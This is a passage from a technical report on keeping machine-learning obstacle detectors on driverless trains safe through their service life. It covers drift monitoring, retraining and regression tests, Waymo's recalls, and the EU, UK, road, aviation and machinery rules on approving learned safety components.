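Comparing this train with the rest of the fleet helps to find the cause. If only this train is affected, the workshop should check its lens. If every train detects the same mast late, a hedge has probably grown in front of it. If detection gets worse on all trains everywhere, the weather or a software update is more likely to be the cause.

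Engineers need a chart for each train and one for the whole fleet. A fleet of 100 trains normally has about 800 late detections a week, with a limit of 884, so ten extra on a single train would not normally push the total over the limit. But if every train's rate of late detections rises from 2% to 2.3%, the total reaches 920 and crosses the limit, even though each train's weekly average rises only from 8 to 9.2. The fleet's limit is probably too tight, because one foggy week affects all trains at once. If the total has varied by 60 from week to week in the past, instead of the 28 that the formula gives, the limit should be 980, and a total of 920 would be within it.

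In ANSI/UL 4600, a safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Suppose the trusted range of 300 metres depends on the claim that the detector finds at most 5% of masts late. In week 8 it finds 4.5% late, so something has changed but the claim still holds, and the workshop has time to clean the lens. Above 5%, the train would have to slow down. *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018) similarly proposes taking thresholds from selected safety requirements and comparing them with operational data.

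A good result on masts is still only weak evidence about people.

### Why the true answers arrive late or never

To measure the miss rate directly, the operator needs a label for each encounter. Staff can label a needless stop the same day, but most misses are never discovered, and a driverless train has no driver to report a near miss.

Even with perfect labels, an operator would be slow to detect a change. The fleet in the earlier example has 500 encounters and five misses a year, so doubling the miss rate would mean ten misses a year. An operator who investigates after any year with ten or more misses would detect the doubling in the first year only about 54% of the time. If one miss in ten ends in a collision, and the operator learns only of those misses, collisions would rise from one every two years to one a year. It could take a decade to distinguish that increase from bad luck.

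Zeller and Schnitzer want a runtime monitor that automatically detects, in real time, any significant drop in the model's performance or significant change in the operating data. Tests like those above can detect changes in the data. Without labels, a drop in performance can be detected only through substitutes such as masts, disagreements between channels, or staged encounters repeated every few months. Staged encounters are the best of these for checking how well the model detects people.

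### Does concept drift matter if people stay the same?

The safe.trAIn project dismissed concept drift, a lasting change in the right answer for the same input, because a human, as Zeller and Schnitzer put it, "will not evolve" during a regional train's lifetime. Some cases support them more than others:

- *Clothing.* Long black hooded coats come into fashion and the detector misses more people at dusk. The right answer for a person in such a coat is the same as before, so this is data drift and the ruling survives. The people are no safer for that, and the project didn't apply a monitor for data drift either.
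- *New vehicles.* A heavy delivery vehicle of a new shape gets stuck on a level crossing. It was always right to brake for something that heavy, so this too is data drift. A delivery robot weighing 25 kilograms is less clear, because the project's detector had to find people and obstacles heavy enough to injure passengers. If the railway later decides to stop for small robots, the right answer for the same image changes.
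- *New habits.* Plastic sheeting beside the rails has always been builders' waste, and the developer labelled it as harmless. Then people without homes begin to shelter under such sheets. The images are the same, but some of them now contain a person.

The last case is concept drift in the dangerous direction, even though people have not evolved. The ruling considers only what people look like, but the right answer also depends on what they do and on what the railway decides to stop for. The ruling also fits poorly with the project's own process, because Zeller and colleagues had listed discovering concept drift as a task of in-service monitoring.

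Concept drift will probably be much rarer than data drift on a railway. Still, a yearly review of the labelling rules with track workers and police who know how people use the line would take little effort. A detector that treats all unexpected objects on the track alike, as AutomatedTrain's does, is less vulnerable to concept drift.

### Should the approved model stay frozen?

Nearly everyone agrees that a safety-critical model should not learn by itself on the train. The harder question is whether the developer should replace an approved model with a retrained one. The argument for leaving it alone goes roughly like this:

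1. The tests in the safety case apply to one version of the model.
2. Retraining may change the model's answer to any image, including those it got right.
3. A new version may therefore have faults that the old one didn't have, and tests may not reveal them.
4. The line, the trains and the people stay close enough to what the tests assumed.
5. So the approved version is safer than a new one.

The first two premises are correct. The third has some support from road vehicles. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled software that could make its cars drive on past a stopped school bus. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November. These dates suggest, but don't prove, that an update introduced the fault.

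The fourth premise is the weak one, because a detector's miss rate can rise even if nobody changes the detector. Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of people when it enters service. Each year, another 0.5% of the people on the track look unlike anyone in the training data, and the detector misses a fifth of them. After five years it misses about 1% of people, which is safe.trAIn's limit.

This is the case against freezing, but it has a questionable premise of its own, that the developer can tell a better version from a worse one. Suppose one retrained version in ten is bad and misses 2% of people. A quick test of 50 encounters would let a bad version through 36% of the time. With an update every month for five years, the railway could expect about two bad releases. If it updated once a year and required 299 encounters without a miss each time, the chance of even one bad release in five years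 would be about one in 800. (A good version that misses 0.5% would fail this strict test nearly four times in five, so the developer would in practice need a longer test that allows a few misses.)

On these invented numbers, the frozen model is safe for a few years, and frequent, lightly tested updates are worse than no updates. It makes sense to freeze the model between releases, test each release thoroughly and set a date by which the developer must show that the old version is still good enough. Meanwhile, the operator can respond to drift without a new model by lowering the speed or closing a section to driverless trains.

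### Finding out what an update affects

Approving an update starts with an impact analysis, which traces the affected claims through the safety argument, as in Kelly and McDermid's damage phase. Jaradat and Bate (2016), in *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk*, warn that seemingly minor changes may have a major impact on a safety case because its parts depend heavily on one another.

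Both authors propose safety contracts as a remedy. A contract sets out guarantees about a component and the assumptions they depend on. For example, it might guarantee that a detector finds 99% of people at 120 metres, assuming a lens with a 30-degree view and a clean image. If the workshop fits a different make of camera that satisfies every assumption, the guarantee still holds. Jaradat hopes that contracts will help engineers identify which parts of the safety case a change affects and reduce the work of repairing it, but describes the preliminary finding only as promising.

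Unwritten assumptions are again the weak point. The new camera may sharpen edges slightly, for example, which could change what the network detects. When the developer retrains the model, the guarantee itself is in doubt. Contracts can't establish that it still holds, but they can show that the braking claims need no new tests.

### Regression tests on old and new cases

A regression test checks that an update hasn't broken anything that worked before. The developer runs both versions on the same recorded encounters and compares them case by case. In an invented example with 2,000 recordings, the old version misses 20 people and the new one 14:

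| | New version finds the person | New version misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| Old version finds the person | 1,974 | 6 |
| Old version misses the person | 12 | 8 |

The new version detects 12 people whom the old one missed, but misses six whom the old one detected. If all six are carrying umbrellas, the developer has probably fixed one weakness and introduced another. The improvement may also be luck. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 18 people they disagree on would occur about a quarter of the time.

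The old test cases can't show whether the update solved the problem that prompted it. If the developer retrained the model because of a problem with people in hooded coats, the test also needs new encounters with such people that were not in the training data.

Recordings can be used to test a new camera only if it was running beside the old one. After the tests on recordings, the new version can run in shadow mode while the approved one controls the brakes. Reviewers then need to look only at cases where the two disagree, which makes the work manageable, but they won't find people whom both versions miss.

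### The test for a significant change

European railway law doesn't require a full new risk assessment for every change. Under Regulation 402/2013, the company proposing a change first decides whether it affects safety. If it does, the company uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is significant, based on six criteria. The last column applies these criteria to a retrained obstacle detector.

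| Criterion | What the company considers | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Failure consequence | The credible worst case, given the safety barriers outside the system | A new blind spot could kill someone |
| Novelty | Whether the change is new to the railway sector or to the company | High at first, lower by the tenth retraining |
| Complexity | How complicated the change is | One file changes, but the output may change for any image |
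| Monitoring | Whether the company can observe the change in service and intervene | Only partly, since most misses leave no record |
| Reversibility | Whether the company can go back to the old system | Yes, if the trains keep the old version |
| Additionality | What recent changes, each judged insignificant, amount to together | Depends on how often the developer has retrained |

If the change is significant, the company must go through the whole risk management process and have an independent body assess it. Otherwise it only has to document why it judged the change not to be significant. The regulation gives no scores or weights for the criteria, so a company in a hurry has some freedom to reach that judgement. The criteria of failure consequence and monitoring seem enough to make nearly every retraining of a detector significant when nobody else is on lookout.

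Additionality is meant to stop small changes from adding up to a large one that escapes assessment. Suppose a company treats a retraining as insignificant if the miss rate rises by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Ten such updates could raise the detector's miss rate from 0.5% to 1.5%. Each version should therefore be at least as good as the last one that an independent body assessed, not just the version before it.

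Separately, the EU's interoperability directive requires a new authorisation for an upgraded vehicle in certain cases, including when the work may adversely affect the vehicle's overall safety.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to avoid a new application for each version of a medical device. Congress gave predetermined change control plans a basis in law in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on plans for AI-enabled software two years later. The manufacturer submits the plan together with the device, and it has three parts:

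1. *A description of the modifications.* The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make.
2. *A modification protocol.* This covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result against fixed criteria and deliver the update.
3. *An impact assessment.* The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

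Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer may release any version that fits the description and passes the protocol. Any other version is subject to the ordinary rules for modified devices, which may require a new application.

A plan for an obstacle detector might allow the developer to retrain the same network with new images from the same cameras on the same lines. It would exclude higher speeds and new sensors. Its protocol might require 500 new staged encounters, a regression test on all old cases and three months in shadow mode. It should also limit how many retrained networks the developer may test, so that a mediocre one is unlikely to pass by luck.

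This would reduce the workload of the assessors, who in the earlier example could review only five of 13 versions a year. But the method suits medicine better than railways. A hospital that uses software to look for tumours can often check the results against later biopsies, for patients who have them. A railway rarely learns which people its detector missed, so the protocol has to rely more on staged tests. A regulator should also be able to suspend the plan when experience in operation contradicts the original safety case.

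### Waymo's recalls over flooded lanes and work zones

Waymo's 2026 recalls show how an operator responds when events disprove an assumption. The details below come mainly from reports published by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Manufacturers write these reports, so the account is Waymo's own.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The error was in assuming that slowing down was enough. The detector had worked, so retraining it would not have helped.

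The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood. Four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. On 6 May the final remedy was still in development, and NHTSA required an amended report describing it. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas later that month because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the first restrictions were not enough.

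The work-zone recall took longer to unfold. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned freeway work zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has improved how its operation deals with closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
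| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Its safety board decides on a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | The software update begins |
| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways |
| 29 June | All driverless vehicles have the update |

Waymo attributed the May events to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the work zone, or both. The update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a work zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help cars that had entered one. The report contains no test results, so outsiders can't judge how much better the new version was.

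On 5 November, 19 weeks after Waymo returned to freeways, three of its cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that a day later another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. On 19 November, Waymo filed a further recall over closed freeway lanes but had not yet finished the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

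The new incidents show that the June update left a serious fault or introduced another. The update may still have made such errors much rarer while the number of freeway journeys grew, but nobody outside Waymo can work out the rate without knowing how many work zones the cars passed correctly. Several cars made the same mistake at one closure, as one would expect in a fleet with identical software.

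The school-bus recall raises the same doubt. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most of the recorded violations came after Waymo had finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Waymo could give better evidence by reporting how many stopped school buses its cars had met since March and how many of those encounters someone had checked.

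## What evidence regulators ask for

Waymo's recall reports contain what American law required, which did not include test results. Regulators can judge a learned component only by the evidence they are entitled to see, and that evidence differs considerably between trains, cars, aircraft and factory robots.

European rail authorities authorise whole vehicles or whole fixed installations, so equipment that contains a trained model, such as an obstacle detector, never gets its own authorisation. Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, who work at the French rail safety authority EPSF, explain this in *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*.

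### How a driverless train gets its authorisation

Under the EU's interoperability directive, 2016/797, a new type of train goes through roughly these steps:

1. *Requirements.* The applicant, usually the manufacturer, lists every rule that applies to the train. Most are in the technical specifications for interoperability (TSIs), which the European Commission adopts for the whole Union. The rest are national.
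2. *Conformity.* A notified body checks the train against the TSIs, and a designated body checks it against the national rules.
3. *Risk.* An independent assessment body reviews how the applicant identified the hazards and why it accepted the remaining risk, under Regulation 402/2013.
4. *Authorisation.* The EU Agency for Railways decides if the train will run in several countries. For a single country, the applicant may choose the national safety authority instead. The authority has a month to check that the file is complete and then up to four months to decide.
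5. *Use.* The operator, which needs a safety certificate of its own, checks that the train suits the route and adds it to its safety management system.

The risk review matters most for an obstacle detector because the bodies that check conformity have no agreed rules for assessing trained perception.

When regulators approve only the whole train, a detector's errors matter according to how they change the train's behaviour. Boucault and colleagues describe a simplified detector that classifies what lies ahead as "no obstacle", "human", "animal", "tree", "rock" or "smoke". The train brakes for a human, an animal, a tree or a rock, but accelerates to the maximum permitted speed for smoke, to limit the risk from fire. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 people on the track, one version of this detector mistakes 200 of them for animals or trees. The train still brakes for everyone, although the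 detector is only 80% accurate. A second version mistakes two people for smoke and recognises the rest, which makes it 99.8% accurate, but the train accelerates towards those two. An assessor who saw only the accuracy figures would approve the second version, even though the first is safer for people on the track.

The authorisation already states an area of use, which today means the networks the train is technically compatible with. Boucault and colleagues suggest widening it to include the top speed, the range of light and weather, and any duties of the operator or workshop. The area of use would then be much the same as the operational design domain, except that an authority would have approved it. The applicant would also have to guarantee that nobody uses the train outside that area.

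The French paper sets four requirements: a demonstrated level of accuracy within the area of use, monitoring to maintain it, the ability to reproduce what the system did in an accident, and staff who can judge its output critically. It also lists 15 open questions about these requirements, including how to show that the training data represent the line and how many tests are enough. According to the paper, the argument is likely to be partly statistical, since a formal proof of accuracy looks out of reach. The paper shows applicants which topics the authority will want to discuss but gives no acceptance criteria.

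### What goes into the safety case

CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026) is the new edition of the European standard for safety-related electronic systems in signalling. Its status is slightly unclear because the Greek standards body's catalogue gives it the stage code of a published standard, dated 15 May 2026, but also labels it a draft. A developer should therefore agree with the assessor which edition to use.

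In the 2018 edition, a safety case has six parts. For an obstacle detector they might contain the following:

1. *Definition of the system.* The exact version of the cameras, computers, software and trained model, and the conditions in which the train will run.
2. *Quality management report.* How the developer prevented and found human mistakes, including wrong labels.
3. *Safety management report.* The hazard log, the safety reviews, and who was independent of whom.
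4. *Technical safety report.* Why the design is safe. This covers correct operation, the effects of faults, outside influences such as heat and vibration, conditions of use, and the results of tests in service before final acceptance.
5. *Related safety cases.* Those of the brakes, for example, on which the detector's own argument relies.
6. *Conclusion.* A statement that the system is acceptably safe if its users respect the stated conditions.

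A trained model strains the fourth part most, which is why safe.trAIn added its "section 2½" for dangerous errors that occur without any fault.

The conditions of use, which are easy to overlook, turn the developer's assumptions into the operator's duties. If the miss rate holds only for a clean lens, the technical safety report has to require cleaning and specify how clean the lens must be and how fast a train may continue with a dirty one. An operator who never receives these conditions can invalidate the safety case by running the train as usual.

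The 2026 edition covers the whole life cycle but concentrates on phases 4 to 10, from specifying the requirements to accepting the system, which come before operation and retirement. When a developer changes part of an older system, the new part should meet the current edition as far as reasonably practicable, and the rest may stay with the previous one. The system may then no longer comply with any single edition. After thirty years of new cameras and retrained models, a train could easily have parts approved under three or four editions, and somebody has to check that their assumptions are still compatible. CENELEC leaves the approval process to the authorities.

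Customers can require more than the standards do. *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024) describes what Deutsche Bahn's long-distance company requires for a robot that drives under parked trains and photographs them to find cracks and torn cables. Although the robot is neither signalling equipment nor part of a train, the company wants its software to follow EN 50716 because it reasons that an inspection at fixed intervals works like a sensor on the train. The supplier must meet every mandatory requirement and justify each "highly recommended" one that it skips, and an independent assessor checks the result.

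No comparable rulebook existed for the trained model, so the company wrote its own requirements, grouped under headings such as data quality, labelling, image coverage, shadow tests and monitoring. It treats them as a minimum for any safety-related AI it develops. This helps its suppliers, but the full argument trees are unpublished, so other railways can't adopt them or find mistakes in them.

### What the operator has to show in service

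EPSF's second requirement is a monitoring process. Boucault and colleagues give examples of changes it should catch, such as a different tint in the windscreen in front of a camera or a new housing for signal lamps. They ask whether the usual procedure for approving changes to the railway is enough, and whether the learned component's approval needs periodic review. There is a good case for periodic review, because an ordinary change procedure starts only when somebody notices a change.

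Regulators' third requirement, reproducibility, is mainly for accident investigators, who need the system as it was at the time and a recording of its inputs. The operator therefore has to keep old versions of the model, along with the processor and software libraries that ran them, since a different processor or library can alter a borderline result. The recordings need a lot of storage. A camera that takes ten colour images a second, each with two million pixels at three bytes per pixel, produces 60 megabytes a second, or about a petabyte in 5,000 hours. Compression reduces this greatly, but it also changes the pixels, so the model may give a different answer in the laboratory.

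A recorder could instead keep only the last ten minutes of data, about 36 gigabytes, and save them after an emergency stop or a collision. This would satisfy an accident investigator, but it would lose almost every case in which the train failed to detect somebody who then stepped aside, because nothing would trigger a save.

The EU's reporting rules also omit cases where the detector misses a person but no accident follows, although these would be the most informative precursor for a driverless train. Under the safety directive, 2016/798, operators send the national authority an annual safety report. The common indicators behind it count accidents and a few precursors, such as broken rails, broken wheels and signals passed at danger. Signals passed at danger are counted even if no accident follows.

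### What the EU AI Act changes for trains

The EU's AI Act gives makers of high-risk AI systems duties that include risk management, data quality, documentation, automatic logging, human oversight and accuracy. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. Most of the Act does not apply to a driverless train's obstacle detector, even though the detector meets this definition.

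This is because Annex I has two sections. The Act applies directly alongside the product laws in Section A, such as the medical devices regulation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex I*). Section B lists laws that have their own approval systems, including the rail interoperability directive and the main laws on cars and civil aviation.

Article 2(2) sets out which parts of the Act still apply to Section B products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote this provision in July 2026. It now states that for high-risk systems related to these products, "only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 shall apply". Article 6(1) covers the classification of systems as high-risk, Article 60a concerns tests, and most of the others amend different laws. The rules on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products,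 apply only once the sector's own law has incorporated the Act's requirements.

According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 106*, the amending article on trains requires future acts under the interoperability directive, including TSIs, to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they concern AI safety components. The Act will therefore apply to the detector only through a TSI, once the Commission writes one that covers such components. Until then, a manufacturer doesn't have to show an assessor that its detector meets the Act's requirements on data or accuracy.

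The same regulation treats industrial machinery more strictly, even though it moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B.

| | Rail | Machinery |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission must do | Take the requirements into account when it adopts acts on AI safety components | Adopt acts that ensure the requirements are reflected |
| Which parts of the Act | Design requirements (Chapter III, Section 2) | The same, plus quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reports |
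| Deadline | None | 2 August 2028 |

Rail already has rules on safety management and accident reporting, which may explain the lighter wording. But those rules don't require anyone to record a detector's misses, so the duties missing from the rail column would help most with through-life assurance.

Human oversight will be hard to translate into a rule for trains. Staff in a control centre can stop a train, but they can't review each detection in the few seconds available. A sensible TSI would probably define oversight as the power to restrict the fleet, for example by lowering its speed in fog, rather than as a person confirming each detection.

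### Which systems on a train count as safety components

The omnibus also redefined a safety component as one that is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. Systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency, convenience or quality control do not count unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

Most cases on a train are easy to classify. Software that advises a driver how to save energy is outside the definition as long as train protection still enforces the speed limit. A camera that counts passengers to predict crowding is also outside it, but one that checks whether somebody is caught in a door is inside. A tram's collision warning should be inside too because, although it assists its user, its whole purpose is to prevent an accident.

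Deutsche Bahn's inspection robot is harder to classify. If it misses a crack, passengers may be in danger, but it stays in the depot and is not obviously a component of the train. In 2024 Walter and Hegemann reported that there was no agreement on whether it was high-risk. The new wording makes the danger easier to recognise but does not settle what the robot is a component of. The company had put the Act's high-risk requirements into its hazard log anyway, which seems the easiest way to deal with such doubt.

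### Tests on public lines under Article 60a

Article 60a, also new, lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in Section B products before approval. A state that does so must adopt a framework and notify the Commission. The developer must agree a test plan with the authority, and public bodies must remove practical obstacles, including those to using public infrastructure. This could help rail projects, which have always had scarce access to track.

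The article also applies most of the Act's conditions for other real-world tests, including a six-month limit that the developer can extend by another six. The earlier fleet of 100 trains, with 500 encounters a year, would have about 250 in the first six months, so it would need the extension to reach the 299 that the zero-failure test requires for a 1% miss rate. A project with two test trains would encounter about ten people in a year, so it would have to stage nearly all the encounters it needs.

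The tests must comply with railway law, but that law may not affect the article "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". A national authority could read this wording as a reminder or as permission to set aside a rule that hinders the test. Relying on the second reading would be unwise for a test in which the detector controls the brakes.

### Britain's action plan

Britain has chosen to apply its existing rules to AI. The Office of Rail and Road's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026), which the rail regulator published on 29 May after three ministers had asked for one, states that its role "is not to regulate AI itself". The plan has six actions. Those most relevant to a driverless train are these:

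- A Digital Safety Strategy, with a chapter on the health and safety risks of digital systems, by the second quarter of the 2026/27 financial year.
- Updated guidance on how railway safety law applies to AI, by the third quarter.
- A report on the use of AI in the authorisation process, by the fourth quarter.
- A report on new regulatory methods, possibly including sandboxes, also by the fourth quarter.

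Developers have been waiting for the first item. The plan says that operators should manage digital risks in the same way as traditional ones and that manufacturers and operators need to cooperate more. The chapter will give further guidance across a digital system's life cycle. In its press release *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI in rail* (2026), the Office of Rail and Road promised both documents by the end of September. That date has passed, and it is unconfirmed whether either has appeared.

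In a procurement notice, the Office of Rail and Road (2025) sought a consultancy to help develop the strategy and the chapter, at a modest estimated cost of £25,000 before tax. The new chapter has some material to build on, because an existing one, *Command, Control and Signalling* (Office of Rail and Road, 2025), already lists software integrity and cyber security among the industry's challenges.

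The plan offers little to anyone who wants a trained obstacle detector approved. Its work on authorisation covers AI as an office tool, for instance to help officials assess applications or help applicants produce evidence. The trial projects it names cover asset management, timetables and network operations. It also follows the view of GBRX, the railway's strategic technology body, that AI does not need wholly new assurance models. That view is right for timetables, where a bad result causes delays. But TÜV Rheinland's verdict on safe.trAIn and EPSF's 15 questions suggest that existing assurance models lack something important when a trained detector is a train's only means of spotting obstacles.

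According to the Office of Rail and Road, a government review of British railway safety law found that the industry was largely unaware of the standards and guidance already available. Some of the most developed of these were written for other kinds of machine.

### Road vehicles

The road-vehicle industry has split the problem between several standards. ISO 26262 covers faults. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera failing to detect a pedestrian in glare. Developers sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They then try to make the known hazardous situations safer and find unknown ones by testing. The standard also covers monitoring after release. It is the closest equivalent in another industry to safe.trAIn's section 2½, and railways could borrow its vocabulary.

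ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds AI-specific provisions on safety requirements for a trained model, the life cycle of data sets, the assurance argument and measures during operation. It is a publicly available specification, a preliminary standard that ISO must confirm, convert or withdraw after a few years. Compliance is voluntary, and the specification sets no universal limit on missed pedestrians.

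ANSI/UL 4600 is built entirely around the safety case. It gives long lists of topics the safety argument must cover and mistakes it should avoid, but leaves the technology and acceptance limits to the developer. An assessor can therefore reject an argument that ignores a topic, such as maintenance or people who behave oddly, without favoring a particular design. The standard also requires independent assessment and safety performance indicators that continue after release.

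The United Nations writes rules that become binding where countries adopt them. UN Regulation 157, for cars that keep their lane on motorways, contains unusually specific tests. If a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is greater than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. The other car must hold its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At a difference of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The formula is the braking sum from the first section divided by the speed, with a braking rate of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 seconds.

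Regulation 157 also requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a recording device, and reports of serious incidents. In early 2026, a UN working party sent forward a broader regulation on automated driving for a vote that June. It would rely more on the manufacturer's argument that the system is safe. The manufacturer would submit this argument as a safety case, pass an audit and tests, then monitor the vehicles in service and report to the authority.

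### Aircraft and industrial robots

The European aviation regulator EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. EASA asks for "learning assurance", a development process in which engineers specify the operating domain, show that the data cover it, keep test data separate, and check that the model performs as well on the aircraft's computer as it did in training. It also asks for monitoring during flight and data recording to support continuing safety assessment. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on formal rules for trustworthy AI, and the omnibus has since tied more of aviation law to the AI Act's requirements, using the same wording as for trains.

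EASA's concept paper covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It does not yet cover advanced automation that acts largely by itself, which is probably where a driverless train's detector would belong. A developer can therefore cite the guidance to support how such a detector was developed, but not to justify running the train without a driver.

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been writing the detailed process standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which was still a draft when EASA opened its consultation. It covers only models trained before delivery, not those that continue to learn in flight. If EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration accept it as a way of meeting their rules, aircraft makers will have a set of steps that an assessor can check one by one, similar to what EN 50716 gives railway programmers.

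For factory robots, the EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires a notified body to assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", even if the manufacturer followed harmonised standards. The machine may not act outside its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must also record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

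"Self-evolving" could mean that a component keeps learning after sale, or only that its behaviour came from learning. Suppose a robot arm stops when a trained network, frozen before delivery, detects a nearby hand. The narrow reading excludes that network, along with nearly every other industrial safety component, while the broad reading includes it. The choice also matters under the AI Act, where a component is high-risk only if its product needs a third-party assessment. A manufacturer who chose the narrow reading could therefore avoid both assessment by a notified body and the future AI requirements. A detector that misses hands is equally dangerous whether or not it learns after sale, which is a reason to prefer the broad reading.

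EUROGIP, a French body concerned with accidents at work, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that moving machinery to Section B removes it from the AI Act's technical obligations. Until the Commission's new requirements arrive, only the Machinery Regulation's own rules will apply to robots, possibly for about 18 months.

The table compares the demands. "Voluntary" means that no general law requires the standard, though an authority or customer may accept it as evidence.

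| Rules | Before approval | At runtime | Afterwards | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail: EN 50129 and Regulation 402/2013 | Defined system and use, hazard log, tests, safety case; no detailed rules for training data | Safe response to faults; conditions of use | Operator monitors; accident reports; review of significant changes | Assessment and notified bodies, then EU agency or national authority |
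| Road: ISO 21448 | Operating limits, search for hazardous situations, tests | Fallbacks where the function is too weak | Field monitoring | Manufacturer; voluntary |
| Road: ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements for model and data, tests, assurance argument | Measures against the model's errors | Monitoring; new assessment after changes | Manufacturer; voluntary |
| Road: ANSI/UL 4600 | Full safety case, including domain, data and tests | Detection of faults and of departure from the domain | Performance indicators; updated safety case | Independent assessor; voluntary |
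| Road: UN Regulation 157 | Fixed driving tests, documents, audit | Monitoring of limits; handover to driver or a safe stop; recorder | Incident reports; approval of relevant changes | Type-approval authority and its technical service |
| Road: UN draft on automated driving | Safety case, audit, track and road tests | Response to faults and to leaving the domain | Monitoring and regular reports | Type-approval authority, or the manufacturer in self-certifying countries |
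| Air: EASA guidance | Domain, data coverage, learning assurance, tests | Monitoring of inputs and outputs | Recorded data; continuing safety assessment | EASA |
| Air: ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Step-by-step development evidence for model and data | Monitors that the system design requires | Controlled changes | Aviation authority, if it accepts the standard |
| Robots: Machinery Regulation | Risk assessment and technical file | Limits on task and space; human correction; decision log | Version log for five years; AI duties to follow | Notified body for self-evolving safety components |

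Most of the rules require a stated domain and some form of monitoring. None sets a general limit on how many people a trained detector may miss.

### Fixed rules or an argued case?

A prescriptive rule specifies what the developer must do or which test the product must pass. Under a safety-case regime, the developer chooses the safety measures and must persuade an assessor that they are sufficient. Most regulatory systems combine the two approaches, and the dispute is over which one they should mainly rely on.

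Fixed rules treat every company alike and let developers know in advance whether their products will pass. Assessors need less specialised judgement, which is an advantage when few of them understand neural networks. Companies also have little room to dispute a result. For example, a car that hits the other vehicle in the cut-in test of Regulation 157 fails, whatever its manufacturer argues.

Rules cover only what their writers foresaw. Britain's offshore industry moved towards safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that operators be required to demonstrate that their installations were safe, because complying with detailed regulations had not ensured it. EN 50716 has a milder form of the same problem, since it advises against machine learning but contains no guidance on making a trained model safer.

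Fixed tests are also poor at catching rare errors. A rule that requires ten successful stops in front of a dummy can expose very bad detectors but provides little evidence about good ones. A detector that misses 10% of people still has a 35% chance of passing, and a developer can train the detector on images of that particular dummy.

Safety cases avoid some of this by making the developer explain why the evidence fits the actual line. The main objection is that the developer writes the case and wants it to succeed. Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage people to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. The Nimrod had a safety case, but the 2009 official review of its loss found that it had become largely a paper exercise. Röhrig admitted that, with learned components, the quality of the result also depends heavily on the assessor.

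There is little evidence on which approach prevents more accidents, partly because the countries and industries that use them differ in many other ways. The choice seems to depend on how well the regulator understands the hazard. Braking is well understood, so a rule in the style of Regulation 157 could require a train at 160 km/h to stop for any obstacle that is visible at least 29.8 seconds ahead, using the earlier braking figures. No rule can yet define "visible" for every person and kind of weather, so that part needs an argument.

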